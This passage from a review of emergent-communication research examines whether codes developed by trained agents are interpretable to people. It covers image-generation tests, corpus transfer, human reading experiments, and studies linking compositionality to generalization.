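A caption mentions only some of what is in a photograph, so a translation score gives no credit for the rest. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, avoid captions by turning messages back into pictures. They train a sender and a receiver on MSCOCO photographs, collect one message of eight symbols for each photograph, and continue training an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on these pairs. The generator then draws a picture from each message for 5,000 new photographs, and separate image networks rate how similar the picture is to the original. Two of these networks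 are CLIP, which was trained on images with text, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone:

| Input to the generator | Similarity, DINOv2 | Similarity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.438 | 0.726 |
| Agents' messages | 0.247 | 0.638 |
| Random symbols | 0.022 | 0.485 |
| Same symbols for every image | 0.031 | 0.492 |

On CLIP, random symbols score two thirds as high as human captions, because the generator draws plausible photographs from almost any input. On DINOv2, random symbols score almost zero, clearly below the agents' messages. A similarity of 0.638 would look far more impressive without the control rows.

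The researchers also generated eight pictures from each input. Pictures from the same message differed by 0.259 on average, compared with 0.176 for a human caption and 0.312 for random symbols. The messages narrow down the picture, but much less than a caption does.

Omoto and Taniguchi then compared their method with older ones. For each photograph, they chose a similar-looking photograph and a dissimilar one, and checked which of the two each method matched with the original's message. Random guessing would pick the similar one 50% of the time.

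| Test | Generated pictures | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of captions loosely controlled | 70.8% | 73.6% (translation) |
| Similarity of captions tightly controlled | 63.3% | 55.4% (translation) |
| Messages differ from the original's by one symbol | 77.7% | 68.8% (concept matching) |
| Messages differ by three symbols | 79.5% | 55.3% (concept matching) |

Topographic similarity scored exactly 50% in the last two tests because they hold constant the message distance it relies on. Each of these tests removes the information that the rival method uses, so the results show that generated pictures capture something the other methods miss. They do not show that generating pictures is better in general, and translation scored slightly higher when captions could differ freely. Another network, a version of CLIP, was used to determine which photographs counted as similar, so people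 might judge some pairs differently.

The same paper shows how much task success can depend on the difficulty of the game. With the same messages and receiver, success fell from 98.8% with 32 randomly chosen candidates to 49.8% with 5,000.

A viewer can easily inspect a generated picture but cannot tell which details came from the message and which the generator added. Omoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that their method does not yet separate, for example, the identity of objects from their layout.

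### Using the code outside the game

Yao and colleagues compared topographic similarity with the performance of language models, using an approach they call corpus transfer. If the agents' code resembles human language, training a language model on it first should help the model learn human text.

The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Across ten languages, training on 2 million symbols of messages lowered perplexity by 24.6% on average compared with no head start. The same amount of Spanish text helped less, but Spanish improved much more as the researchers added text. Yao and colleagues also tried altered messages, using 15 million symbols:

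| Text used for the head start | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Agents' messages | 198 | 375 |
| Messages with their symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random numbers instead of images | 245 | 489 |
| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

Messages from an untrained sender made results worse, so the benefit depends on training. Shuffling the symbols within each message preserved more than 80% of the benefit, so most of it must come from which symbols occur and which occur together, and little from their order.

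The benefit does not depend on meaning either, since a made-up language of meaningless balanced brackets also lowered perplexity. Image captioning is a better test of whether meaning matters, because the messages have to fit the images. With 5,000 captioned images for fine-tuning, pretraining on agents' messages raised BLEU from 14.1 to 15.3, while pretraining on English captions raised it to 18.5. With the full set of about 500,000 captions, neither kind of pretraining made much difference.

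Yao and colleagues also trained a translator on pairs of messages and captions for 50,000 images. Its translation quality predicted the benefit for Romanian and Hebrew better than task success did, with correlations of 0.757 and 0.829. However, a translator trained on pairs can learn an arbitrary list of names, so messages can score well without having readable parts.

### How much the tool contributes

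A powerful translator can make a code look more meaningful than it is, because it has learned what captions or photographs usually contain and can fill gaps in a message with likely details. The papers mostly control for this by running the same tool on random messages or on messages from untrained agents. This shows that the trained messages matter, but it is an easy test to pass. Random messages have no regularities to learn, so the translator may fail to produce anything that resembles a caption. A stricter control would compare each translation of the trained agents' messages with the captions of a different image. Any remaining score would come from phrases that fit most photographs.

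Tests that require a choice are less vulnerable to generic translations. If a translator produced "a man standing on a street" for every message, it would earn some BLEU points, but a listener who had to pick between two photographs would be guessing. The color and bird games of Andreas and colleagues require a choice, as do the comparisons between photographs in *EmCom-Diffusion*.

A translator can also handle repeated messages by memorizing what each whole message means. In Levy and colleagues' games, between 93% and 99% of the messages for test images had already occurred in training, so good results on them are weak evidence that anyone could work out a new message.

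Researchers can see more directly how much work the reader does by using probing classifiers, models trained to predict an attribute from a message. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* used one. A probe that can treat every message as a separate case can recover the color perfectly from codes A, B and C. A simpler probe that adds up a weight for each symbol in each position still gets code A right every time, but it can get at most three of code B's four messages right, because color in code B depends on whether the two symbols are equal. A large gap between a strong probe and a simple one suggests that the information is present but takes some work to extract. Neither probe estimates how much work a person could manage.

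Levy and colleagues propose another check for future work: translating a message into English and back, then testing whether the receiver still identifies the target. This would catch translations that lose information, but it would miss some wrong ones. If a translator always turned code A's aa into "a dog on a sofa" and that sentence back into aa, the receiver would succeed every time although the English was false. A correct translation must also let someone who has never seen the message pick the right object from the English sentence. Even then, that person has read English and may still be unable to read aa.

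## How well do people do when they try to read the messages?

The direct way to test whether people can read a code is to show them messages and count how often they get the meaning right. The experiments below date from 2016 to 2022, and their results are hard to compare because the readers got different kinds of help. Some saw English words, some saw a map with most of the messages already labeled, and some had to work out the meanings by playing the game.

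### Symbols with English names

Lazaridou and colleagues tied their symbols to English before they brought in human readers. Their sender spent about half of its training playing the referential game and the other half learning to name objects in photographs, with 100 symbols for 100 English names. The sender did not always use the symbols as taught, but the agents still reached full task success. In the 632 test pairs whose target had a taught name, the sender used that name's symbol 47% of the time, far above the 1% expected by chance.

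For the test with people, they trained a sender in the same way, but using regions cut from everyday photographs. They then selected up to three pairs of images for each symbol, 298 pairs in all. For each pair, ten crowd workers chose the image more related to the English name attached to the symbol. The workers chose the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The sender rarely had a suitable word, so it had to use words loosely. Other people's descriptions of these images contained one of the 100 taught words for only 25 of the 298 pairs. All ten workers chose the right picture when the sender sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight of ten did when it sent "fence" for a patch of land.

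Because the workers saw English words, the 68% measures how well the words the sender was taught carry over to new pictures. A useful comparison would be a network that had learned only to name objects and had never played the game. If people did equally well with its words on the same pairs, the game would have added nothing to the code's readability.

### A map with one unlabeled dot

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, tested people on tokens without English names. The tokens were a small set of points on a plane, and the agents learned where to put them. A reader can therefore see whether two tokens are close together or far apart, whereas any two ordinary symbols are equally different.

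The sender saw a photograph from one of ten classes, six of them animals and four of them vehicles, and the receiver chose between that photograph and one from another class. Two features of the training encouraged a layout that people would find sensible:

- A correct choice earned 1. A mistake within the same group, such as a cat for a dog, still earned 0.75, while confusing an animal with a vehicle earned 0.
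- Random noise shifted every message a little, so the receiver could easily mix up tokens that were close together.

The agents therefore did better when the tokens for animals were far from the tokens for vehicles, while putting the cat token next to the dog token did little harm. The researchers also trained the sender directly to use a different token for each class, because the agents had trouble learning this from the reward alone. This training did not specify where to put the tokens.

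Participants saw a map with eight blue dots labeled by class and one unlabeled red dot. The instructions told them that the red dot was the message they had received, and asked which of two images it most likely referred to. The images came from the two classes that had no label on the map, always one animal and one vehicle. The study collected 2,093 usable answers from 253 people. The researchers trained five sets of agents from scratch and, for comparison, made a map from a language model's numerical representations of the class names.

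| Source of the map | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, run 1 | 294 | 49% |
| Agents, run 2 | 301 | 76% |
| Agents, run 3 | 296 | 70% |
| Agents, run 4 | 300 | 79% |
| Agents, run 5 | 305 | 74% |
| Language model | 597 | 66% |

The average for the five runs is 70%, with a standard error of 5 points. The difference from the language model's 66% is not significant at the 5% level (p = .073). In run 1, the agents never reached a high reward and their animal and vehicle tokens did not separate. Without that run, the difference is highly significant. Leaving it out is reasonable because Tucker and colleagues could see the failure without asking any participants, but anyone planning to train such agents would want to know that one run in five failed.

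People could do well with very little understanding of the code. One image always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so they only had to judge which group of dots the red one belonged to. They never had to tell a cat from a dog, and the 0.75 reward gave the agents little reason to make that easy. The result is good evidence that people can pick up one broad distinction from the layout of an unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show whether they could name the ten classes.

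The researchers also tested communication from people to agents, using agents that had learned from 100 labeled examples to link their tokens to English class names. People wrote descriptions of the photographs, and software turned these into points for the agents to interpret. The agents chose the right image 70% of the time for classes they had seen in training and 56% of the time for new ones, where chance was again 50%.

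### Learning the code by playing

Without a legend, a person has to work out what the tokens mean from what happens after each one. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* with a game in which a parent searches a grid for a lost child. The child sends one token to help the parent find it. In self-play, the agents had come to use nine tokens, each standing for a patch of the grid, and tokens close together on the plane tended to stand for nearby patches.

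The researchers recruited 106 people and kept the 76 who finished and passed an attention check. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. The screen showed the tokens as numbered dots, and no one told the participants what the dots meant. As the parent, a person saw one dot highlighted for the whole round and had to find the child in at most 20 steps. As the child, the person chose a dot and then watched a replay of where the parent had gone.

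Half of the participants used the agents' own layout. The other half used ordinary symbols arranged in the same pattern but assigned to the dots at random for each person. Both groups could learn the dots one by one, but only the first could also infer that the dot beside the one for the top left corner probably meant somewhere close to that corner.

Teams that used the agents' layout took 12.74 steps on average, and the other teams took 13.64 (p = .017). Nearly all of this advantage came from the rounds in which people sent the messages, which took 13.09 steps with the agents' layout and 14.54 without it. When people read the messages, the difference was not significant, at about 12.4 steps with the layout and 12.7 without it, estimated from the averages. Karten and colleagues suggest that a person who gets an unhelpful message keeps exploring anyway, while an agent does not.

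If so, the number of steps is an imprecise measure of how well people read the messages, because a person can find the child without understanding the token. The experiment also had no group that played without messages, so it is unclear how much the tokens helped in either condition. People decided faster over the 20 rounds, which Karten and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning the code. But the number of steps did not clearly fall, and people could also have become faster because they were getting used to the screen.

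In a second experiment, people drove a car through a junction among other cars they could not see. The other cars were agents, and a program decoded their messages and drew warning triangles where cars were likely to be. People got through safely in 74.6% of rounds when the agents sent messages all the time, and in 79 to 80% when they sent them 30% or 50% of the time. This is evidence that too many messages can overload people, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could read the code, because the participants never saw a token.

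### Learning from an agent's examples

A message can also be an example. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network, which is given a concept, to choose examples that help a student network guess it. If the two train together, they can develop any code. The teacher might show a giraffe to mean "dog", and this would work as long as the student had learned the same convention.

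They compared this joint training with a procedure in two steps:

1. Train the student on random, genuine examples of each concept.
2. Stop training the student, and train the teacher to choose the examples from which this student learns best.

A student trained in this way has learned to link "red" with red examples, so the teacher has to choose red things. To teach "red", the teacher picked a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which share only their color. With the two-step procedure, 87% of the teacher's pairs shared only the properties that defined the concept, compared with 36% of random pairs and none of the teacher's pairs under joint training.

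In the first test with people, 80 participants learned ten concepts of this kind. Half saw two examples chosen by the teacher, and half saw two random examples. Each person then decided whether each of four new images belonged to the concept, and two images always did. The teacher's group was right 76% of the time and the other group 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the second test, 60 people learned about lines. Each concept had two typical lengths, such as 4 and 12, and participants again saw two examples. They then rated how likely each of five lines was to belong to the concept, on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct only if both correct lines were rated above 3 and the other three lines were rated 3 or lower. The teacher's group got 18% of the concepts right and the random group 8%. Both figures are far below the earlier 76%, but guessing is also much less successful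 here. Someone rating at random would get a concept right about 3.5% of the time (0.4² × 0.6³).

Many people in this test also seem to have wrongly assumed that a concept covered one range of lengths, so after seeing lines of 4 and 12, they thought a line of 8 would belong too. The student network had learned in training that there were two typical lengths. A message can therefore be clear to an agent but mislead a person who makes different assumptions about its possible meanings.

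Milli and colleagues showed that their teacher's examples help people somewhat more than random ones. But no participants saw examples from a jointly trained teacher, whose choices most resemble an emergent protocol. Those choices looked arbitrary to the researchers, and people would probably have done badly with them, but the study did not measure how badly.

### Messages that people already know how to read

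Some researchers avoid the need for a legend by giving agents a form of message that people already understand. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, trained agents to play a referential game in English, using both the game and 5,000 image captions written by people. Then 45 students played as both speaker and listener, sometimes with an agent and sometimes with each other. The listener chose among ten images, so chance was 10%. People did better with these agents than with agents trained by earlier methods, and of all the agents tested, these came closest to matching the success of two people playing together.

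Gupta and colleagues did not tell participants who their partner was and never paired them with the same agent two games in a row. This was meant to keep people from learning an agent's private habits, such as always calling cats "onions". The experiment therefore tests what people understand without practice, while the game with the lost child gave people 20 rounds to get used to one code.

The researchers also removed some captions that people wrote during the test. They had five listeners play a game with each caption, and kept it only if at least four games had the same outcome and the caption shared enough words with an existing description of the image. These rules probably removed many confusing captions, so the comparison with human pairs reflects fairly clear, conventional writing.

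Drawings are another form of message that people can read without lessons. In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained a sender to draw a photograph with 20 straight black lines and a receiver to find that photograph among 100. Agents trained only on this game succeeded, but people could not decipher their sketches.

Mihai and Hare then added a second goal. Both agents saw images through a network that had learned to recognize objects before the game and did not change during it. The new goal penalized the sender if the network's internal features for the sketch and the photograph were very different. This made the sketches easier for people to interpret, with little or no loss in task success. In a pilot study, six people each played 150 games with the agents, and Mihai and Hare concluded that a sender trained with the penalty could play successfully with a person.

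### What the different designs measure

No one can read an arbitrary symbol without a key. The tests that gave people no key used English or drawings, so their results depend on how well the agents kept to conventions people already knew. The other tests gave people a key or let them work one out.

| Design | Help for the reader | Chance | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| English names for symbols | Knowledge of English | 50% | The agent uses taught words sensibly |
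| Map with eight of ten labels | Most of the key | 50% | The layout separates broad groups |
| Numbered dots in a game | Practice | Not measured | People can use the code, or can manage without it |
| Two examples of a concept | General ideas about categories | 50% or about 3.5% | The examples suit people's assumptions |
| English captions | Knowledge of English | 10% | The agent writes clear captions |

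A person who learns a code through practice can use it without a legend, which is closest to what we usually mean by knowing a language. The lost-child game comes close to testing this, but it does not score the person's reading separately from their searching. The "Secret Spy Codes" experiment tests it more directly, but belongs with the question of whether compositionality scores predict learning. Reading words invented by language models is a different problem, because those models start from human language.

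### Why a two-way choice can flatter a code

A reader who chooses between two images can do well while understanding very little. In the world of ten colors and ten shapes, suppose a reader can tell from a message only whether the object has one of five warm colors or one of five cool ones. This is one bit of information, out of the roughly 6.6 needed to identify one of 100 objects. If the other image shows a random different object, its color is in the other group in 50 of 99 cases, and the reader chooses correctly. In the remaining cases they guess, so they score about 75% overall, higher than the 68% in the test with English names.

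The table shows how the same reader would do with more candidates, and how a better reader, who understands every color but no shapes, would do:

| What the reader understands | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | All 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Warm or cool color | 75% | 20% | 2% |
| Exact color, no shape | 95% | 67% | 10% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reader who understands no shapes is almost indistinguishable from one who understands everything when there are only two candidates, but the difference is obvious with all 100. Using ten candidates shows much more than using two, and requires only a few more images on the screen.

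A common way to correct for guessing is

share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This correction gives 36% for the English names and 40% for the average of the agents' maps. For the concepts in the teaching experiment, it gives 52% with the teacher's examples and 42% with random ones. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which is often wrong. The reader who can only tell warm colors from cool ones would be scored as knowing half of the messages, although that reader cannot identify a single object. The correction makes scores with different chance levels easier to compare, but it can't make up for a test with easy questions.

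Scores also depend on which two images the reader has to choose between. In the map experiment, a reader who could only tell animals from vehicles could have scored 100%, because the two images never came from the same group. Choosing between two animals would have been much harder.

### Legends and small samples

The map's legend helped participants by giving the meaning of eight of the ten tokens and by showing a tidier code than the agents used. The researchers labelled each dot with the token that the sender used most often for its class over 1,000 rounds. The map therefore left out any other tokens the sender sometimes used for a frog, for example, but a person reading the agents' actual messages would have to interpret them. A useful control would be to show some participants the map with its labels shuffled. If they still scored above 50%, something other than the legend would have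 to explain it.

A large number of answers can make a result look more certain than it is. With 300 answers, a score of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points if all the answers are independent. But scores for the agents' maps ranged from 49% to 79%, so the training run a code came from matters more than the number of people who read it. With the five runs as the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 55% to 84%, which includes both the language model's 66% and scores barely above chance. The reported p-value of .073 treats the 2,093 answers as independent, although each person gave about eight of them and they concerned only a few maps.

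The same problem affects the test with English names. Its 2,980 judgments leave no real doubt that people beat chance with that sender's words, but the sender came from one training run, and another might do noticeably better or worse. Similarly, if six people play 150 games each, we get 900 results but learn little about how much people differ. With the teaching examples, the sample was large enough to make a 5-point gap highly significant (p < 0.001), but that doesn't mean the gap was large.

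### Symbols that no outsider has tried to read

Researchers also call codes interpretable without testing them on people. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained two agents on 1.3 million photographs with no labels and no pretrained networks. Each message was a single symbol from a vocabulary of up to 2,048. In the version with the most readable code, the receiver found the target among 128 photographs in 81.5% of test rounds.

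They describe the code as "partially interpretable" for two reasons. First, the symbols matched the human labels of the photographs much better than chance, with a normalized mutual information of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, when they looked at random photographs for each of the nine most common symbols, some groups were easy to describe, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. Others were harder, such as one that seemed to contain things that glow in the dark.

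This inspection is a kind of reading test, but the readers had designed the agents and described each group after seeing its pictures. People can find a theme in many collections of photographs, so a description that fits pictures they have already seen is weak evidence. A stricter test would be to show outsiders a few photographs that share a symbol, then ask them which of ten new photographs the sender gave the same symbol. Dessì and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are still needed to determine whether their code is clear enough for people to work with.

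## Can agents succeed with a code that people cannot follow?

Agents can get every training round right with a code that makes no sense to a person. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed this with small recurrent networks trained from scratch. Several groups had recently reported that agents developed human-readable codes just from being rewarded for a task, and Kottur and colleagues wanted to know when this happens.

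### A question-and-answer game

The agents' world had 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four styles (such as dotted or filled) and four shapes. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, couldn't see the object but knew which two of its attributes to name, such as color and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The questioner then named the two values. Both agents earned 1 if it was right and lost 10 if it was wrong. Because the answerer didn't know which attributes mattered, the agents had a reason to communicate in both directions.

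Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, in three versions of the game:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both values right, training objects | Both values right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
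| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Random guessing would get both values right 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time. The results on new objects are imprecise because the test seems to have had only 78 questions (13 objects with six tasks each).

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the question and used its two replies to name the whole object. The questioner then looked up the values it needed. Some objects had several names. For example, (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a filled red triangle. New objects had no agreed name, so the agents usually failed on them.

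The second version has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value, which could support a readable code, but the agents didn't develop one. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate the pair of attributes, for example X for style and shape in either order, and used its second symbol inconsistently. The answerer used both replies together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The second reply had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol could stand for different attributes in different tasks.

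Only the third version produced a code that Kottur and colleagues could write down as a short dictionary. One agent used X to ask for the color, Y for the shape and Z for the style. The other agent's reply of 2 meant square after Y, and its reply of 4 meant red after X.

These restrictions worked because they left the agents little freedom. Two replies from four symbols give 16 combinations, exactly enough for the 16 pairs of values in a task. An answerer without memory can base its reply only on the object and the latest question. Suppose the questioner uses Y both when it needs color and shape and when it needs shape and style. In the first task, the reply to Y can't carry any information about style, because all 16 combinations are needed for color and shape. In the second, it can't carry any information about color, so the reply can depend only on shape. This argument assumes that the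 questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task.

The method requires the researcher to know the number of attributes and values in advance, which is rarely possible with photographs. Small channels can also prevent agents from learning at all. In the reconstruction games of Chaabouni and colleagues, agents in large worlds needed more possible messages than there were objects. Even the most compact successful run in each setting had, on average, 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects.

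### Agents that agree with each other but not with the pictures

Kottur and colleagues gave their agents each object as a list of attributes, but agents that see photographs may notice none of the things that people do. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated the 2016 picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues in two versions. In one, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two concepts, for example two different beavers. The second version was meant to make the agents communicate about concepts instead of details of a particular picture.

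A pretrained image network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, which each agent then converted into its own internal representation. To compare two sets of representations, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured the similarity of every pair of photographs in each set and correlated the two lists of similarities. This is the same idea as topographic similarity, but it uses the agents' internal representations instead of their messages. They ran each game 100 times and counted a run as successful if the agents earned at least 80% of the possible reward:

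| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and image network | Receiver and image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful agents came to represent the photographs in almost the same way as each other, but differently from the image network. Similarities between photographs could change drastically. For example, the similarity between two avocados was 0.82 in the image network and −0.27 in the sender, while that between a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

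In both versions of the game, photographs of the same concept became less alike to the sender. This counts against the explanation that the agents had merely stopped distinguishing between, say, one dog and another because the game never required it, since that should have made the photographs more alike.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. These took the place of the image network's output, so the agents received input with no objects in it at all. The results below are the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%:

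| Agents trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents in the second row did better with random numbers than in the game they had trained for. This is strong evidence that they could succeed without recognizing any concept. It doesn't prove that they ignored concepts when they saw real photographs, but the changes in similarity also suggest that they did.

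Bouchacourt and Baroni suspect that the sender compared the two inputs instead of naming the target. In more than 99% of random pairs, the sender's most likely symbol changed when they swapped the target and the other input. This is weak evidence on its own, because any successful sender has to send different symbols for the two targets. But if they are right, no dictionary of the symbols could work, because the symbol for a photograph of a beaver would depend on what the other photograph showed.

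Agents trained on photographs do not always develop a code that people cannot follow. In the 2021 system of Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, agents chose among many more photographs, and their symbols matched human labels much better than chance.

### Which games reward similar meanings

When a code has fewer messages than there are objects, some objects have to share a message. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that whether these objects have something in common depends on the game. They call a code "semantically consistent" if two objects that share a message are, on average, closer to each other than two objects picked at random.

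One of their proofs uses the twelve numbers from −6 to 6, leaving out zero, and six messages. Suppose a sender uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. A more sensible sender would pair neighbors, such as 1 with 2 and −5 with −6. The two senders do equally well in a game where the receiver picks the target from two candidates, but not in a game where it has to reproduce the number:

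| Numbers that share a message | Right choice between two candidates | Average squared error when reproducing the number |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites (1 and −1) | 92% | 15.2 |
| Neighbors (1 and 2) | 92% | 0.25 |
| All twelve (no information) | 50% | 15.2 |

In the choice game, the receiver only has to guess when both candidates have the same message. With two candidates drawn independently, the best possible success rate is

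success = 1 − ½ · Σ P(m)²

P(m) is the share of objects that get message m, and the sum runs over all messages. The formula depends only on how many objects share each message, so any sender that spreads the objects evenly over the messages is optimal, even if it assigns them at random. In the reproduction game, the receiver's best guess for a message is the average of the objects that share it. For opposites, that average is always 0, so the message doesn't help the receiver. The best sender groups objects that lie close together, as a standard clustering algorithm would.

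Every optimal code in the reproduction game is semantically consistent if the receiver can learn any response to a message, the sender can learn at least one consistent code, and the reward depends on how close the answer is. The choice game has no such guarantee. If the reproduction game rewards only exact answers, the best sender maximizes the information in its messages, and it again makes no difference which objects share a message.

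This guarantee is much weaker than readability. Any code that gives every object its own message is consistent, even if the messages are arbitrary names. Ben Zion and colleagues define a stricter property, which also requires similar messages to go to similar objects, and prove that the reproduction game leads to it under additional conditions on the receiver. Their experiments on this property were inconclusive.

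They tested the main prediction with pictures of colored shapes and of handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. For each code, they measured how much pictures with the same message varied, then shuffled the messages among the pictures and measured again. The last column below gives how much lower the variation was with the original messages than with the shuffled ones. To measure task success, they had all agents try to find the target among 41 candidates. Agents from the reproduction game picked the candidate closest to their own reproduction.

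| Pictures and training game | Task success | Different messages | Topographic similarity | Reduction in variation within a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reproduction | 32% | 307 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Shapes, choice | 62% | 252 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Digits, reproduction | 88% | 2,524 | 0.37 | 64% |
| Digits, choice | 79% | 402 | 0.36 | 31% |

With shapes, the agents trained on the choice game found the target twice as often but grouped the pictures much less sensibly. Their code was still better than a shuffled one, so networks do not necessarily learn the arbitrary groupings that the theorem allows in the choice game. The code for digits scored high, but a person would need an enormous dictionary to read it, because the 5,440 test pictures produced 2,524 different messages, about one for every two pictures. Because the agents were rewarded for reproducing pixels, "similar" here also means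 similar in pixels, which people may not care about.

An earlier paper, *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020), reported the opposite result. Codes from a referential game had higher topographic similarity than codes from a reconstruction game. This does not contradict the theorem, which shows only that a choice game can reward an arbitrary code, not that it must produce one. The reported p-value of about 10⁻²⁹ probably overstates the certainty, because the test compared two training curves, and neighboring points on a curve are not independent.

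The choice of candidates can also change what messages mean. If the other candidates always have a different label from the target, the sender does best when each message covers only one label. If they always have the same label as the target, as in a game that shows only pictures of the digit 7, the sender has a reason to use different messages for different 7s, and the messages will tend to carry little information about which digit a picture shows.

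### Do codes need structure to work for new objects?

A common argument for compositional codes is that they should help agents generalize to combinations of attributes left out of training. If this were true, success on new objects would be evidence of a readable code, but researchers disagree about whether it is.

Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on 90% of the possible objects and tested them on the other 10%. Agents generalized almost perfectly when the world was large enough. The researchers correlated accuracy on new objects with topographic similarity and the two disentanglement scores, separately for each of 141 combinations of world size and channel size. At least one of the three correlations was significant at the 1% level in only 4 combinations, about what chance would produce.

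This test could miss a moderate relationship, because a typical setting had ten training runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at that level. A second analysis doesn't depend on significance. In a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, the codes that reached over 98% accuracy on new objects had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. So agents can generalize with codes that have almost none of the structure these scores detect.

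Structure still seems to help. Among codes with a positional score above 0.5, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new objects, compared with 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that a clear assignment of positions to attributes is enough for generalization but not necessary.

Kharitonov and Baroni did not study emergent codes in their experiment. They wrote two codes by hand, trained only a receiver, and kept a fifth of the objects for testing. In the first code, each symbol gave one of the two attributes. The second was their larger relative of code B, built from the difference and the sum of the two values. They also varied what the receiver had to answer. These are the results for one type of receiver:

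| Code | What the receiver had to name | Passes over the data to learn the training objects | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute per symbol | The two attributes | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| Difference and sum | The two attributes | 20.1 | 0.08 |
| One attribute per symbol | Difference and sum | 20.1 | 0.06 |
| Difference and sum | Difference and sum | 5.5 | 0.97 |

On a third task, which mixed the attributes differently, receivers learned both codes at about the same speed and got nothing right on new objects. Generalization therefore depended on how well the code matched the required answer, and neither code was better in itself.

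Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that the emphasis on compositionality may come from a "human-centric bias", and that researchers should aim directly for fast learning, transmission and generalization. This is reasonable advice for people who only need agents to perform well. But someone who wants to know an object's color and shape has the same task as the receivers in the first two rows, where the readable code scored 0.97 and the other code scored 0.08.

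Their second row also seems to conflict with the results of Chaabouni and colleagues, whose agents generalized with codes that scored poorly. But those senders and receivers had learned together, so each could adapt to the other. The codes may also have had regularities that the scores did not detect, such as the symbol that resolved ambiguities in the code with a positional score of 0.70. To see how well the codes worked for newcomers, Chaabouni and colleagues ran 30 games, kept only the pairs that reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects, froze their senders, and trained new receivers on the messages. For receivers like the original ones, the positional score correlated at 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new objects. For a simpler type of network, the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.50. A code can generalize well for the pair that developed it and still be hard for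 an outsider to learn.

Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023) report contrary evidence in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*. They found a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and generalization, and therefore chose topographic similarity as the score for their experiments. A correlation that strong should have been significant in dozens of the settings Chaabouni and colleagues tested, so the two findings differ.

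The experiments also differed in ways that could explain this. Cheng and colleagues trained 30 pairs of agents on 5,315 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes of ten values. That is about half a percent of the objects, compared with 90% in the other study. Agents that see so few examples may have to rely more on regular patterns, while agents that have seen most combinations can also manage with irregular ones. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by varying only the share of objects used in training.

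The 30 codes also had a narrow range of topographic similarity, from 0.26 to 0.43. The correlation therefore shows which of these fairly unstructured codes generalized better, but not that any of them was readable.

The two sides agree more about learning. Cheng and colleagues trained new networks to imitate each of the 30 senders and receivers, without playing the game. Imitators needed fewer passes over the data to learn codes with higher topographic similarity; the correlation was −0.65 for senders and −0.80 for receivers. The new receivers of Chaabouni and colleagues also learned structured codes faster. Experiments with human learners are needed to determine whether people do too.

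### Receivers that group symbols at random

People understand sentences by grouping words into phrases. In "the dog with the red collar barked", we know that the dog barked and the collar is red. If agents' messages contained phrases, a receiver that grouped the symbols wrongly should misunderstand them. But in 2024, Kato and others found that a receiver grouping symbols at random could still do very well on objects it had not seen in training.

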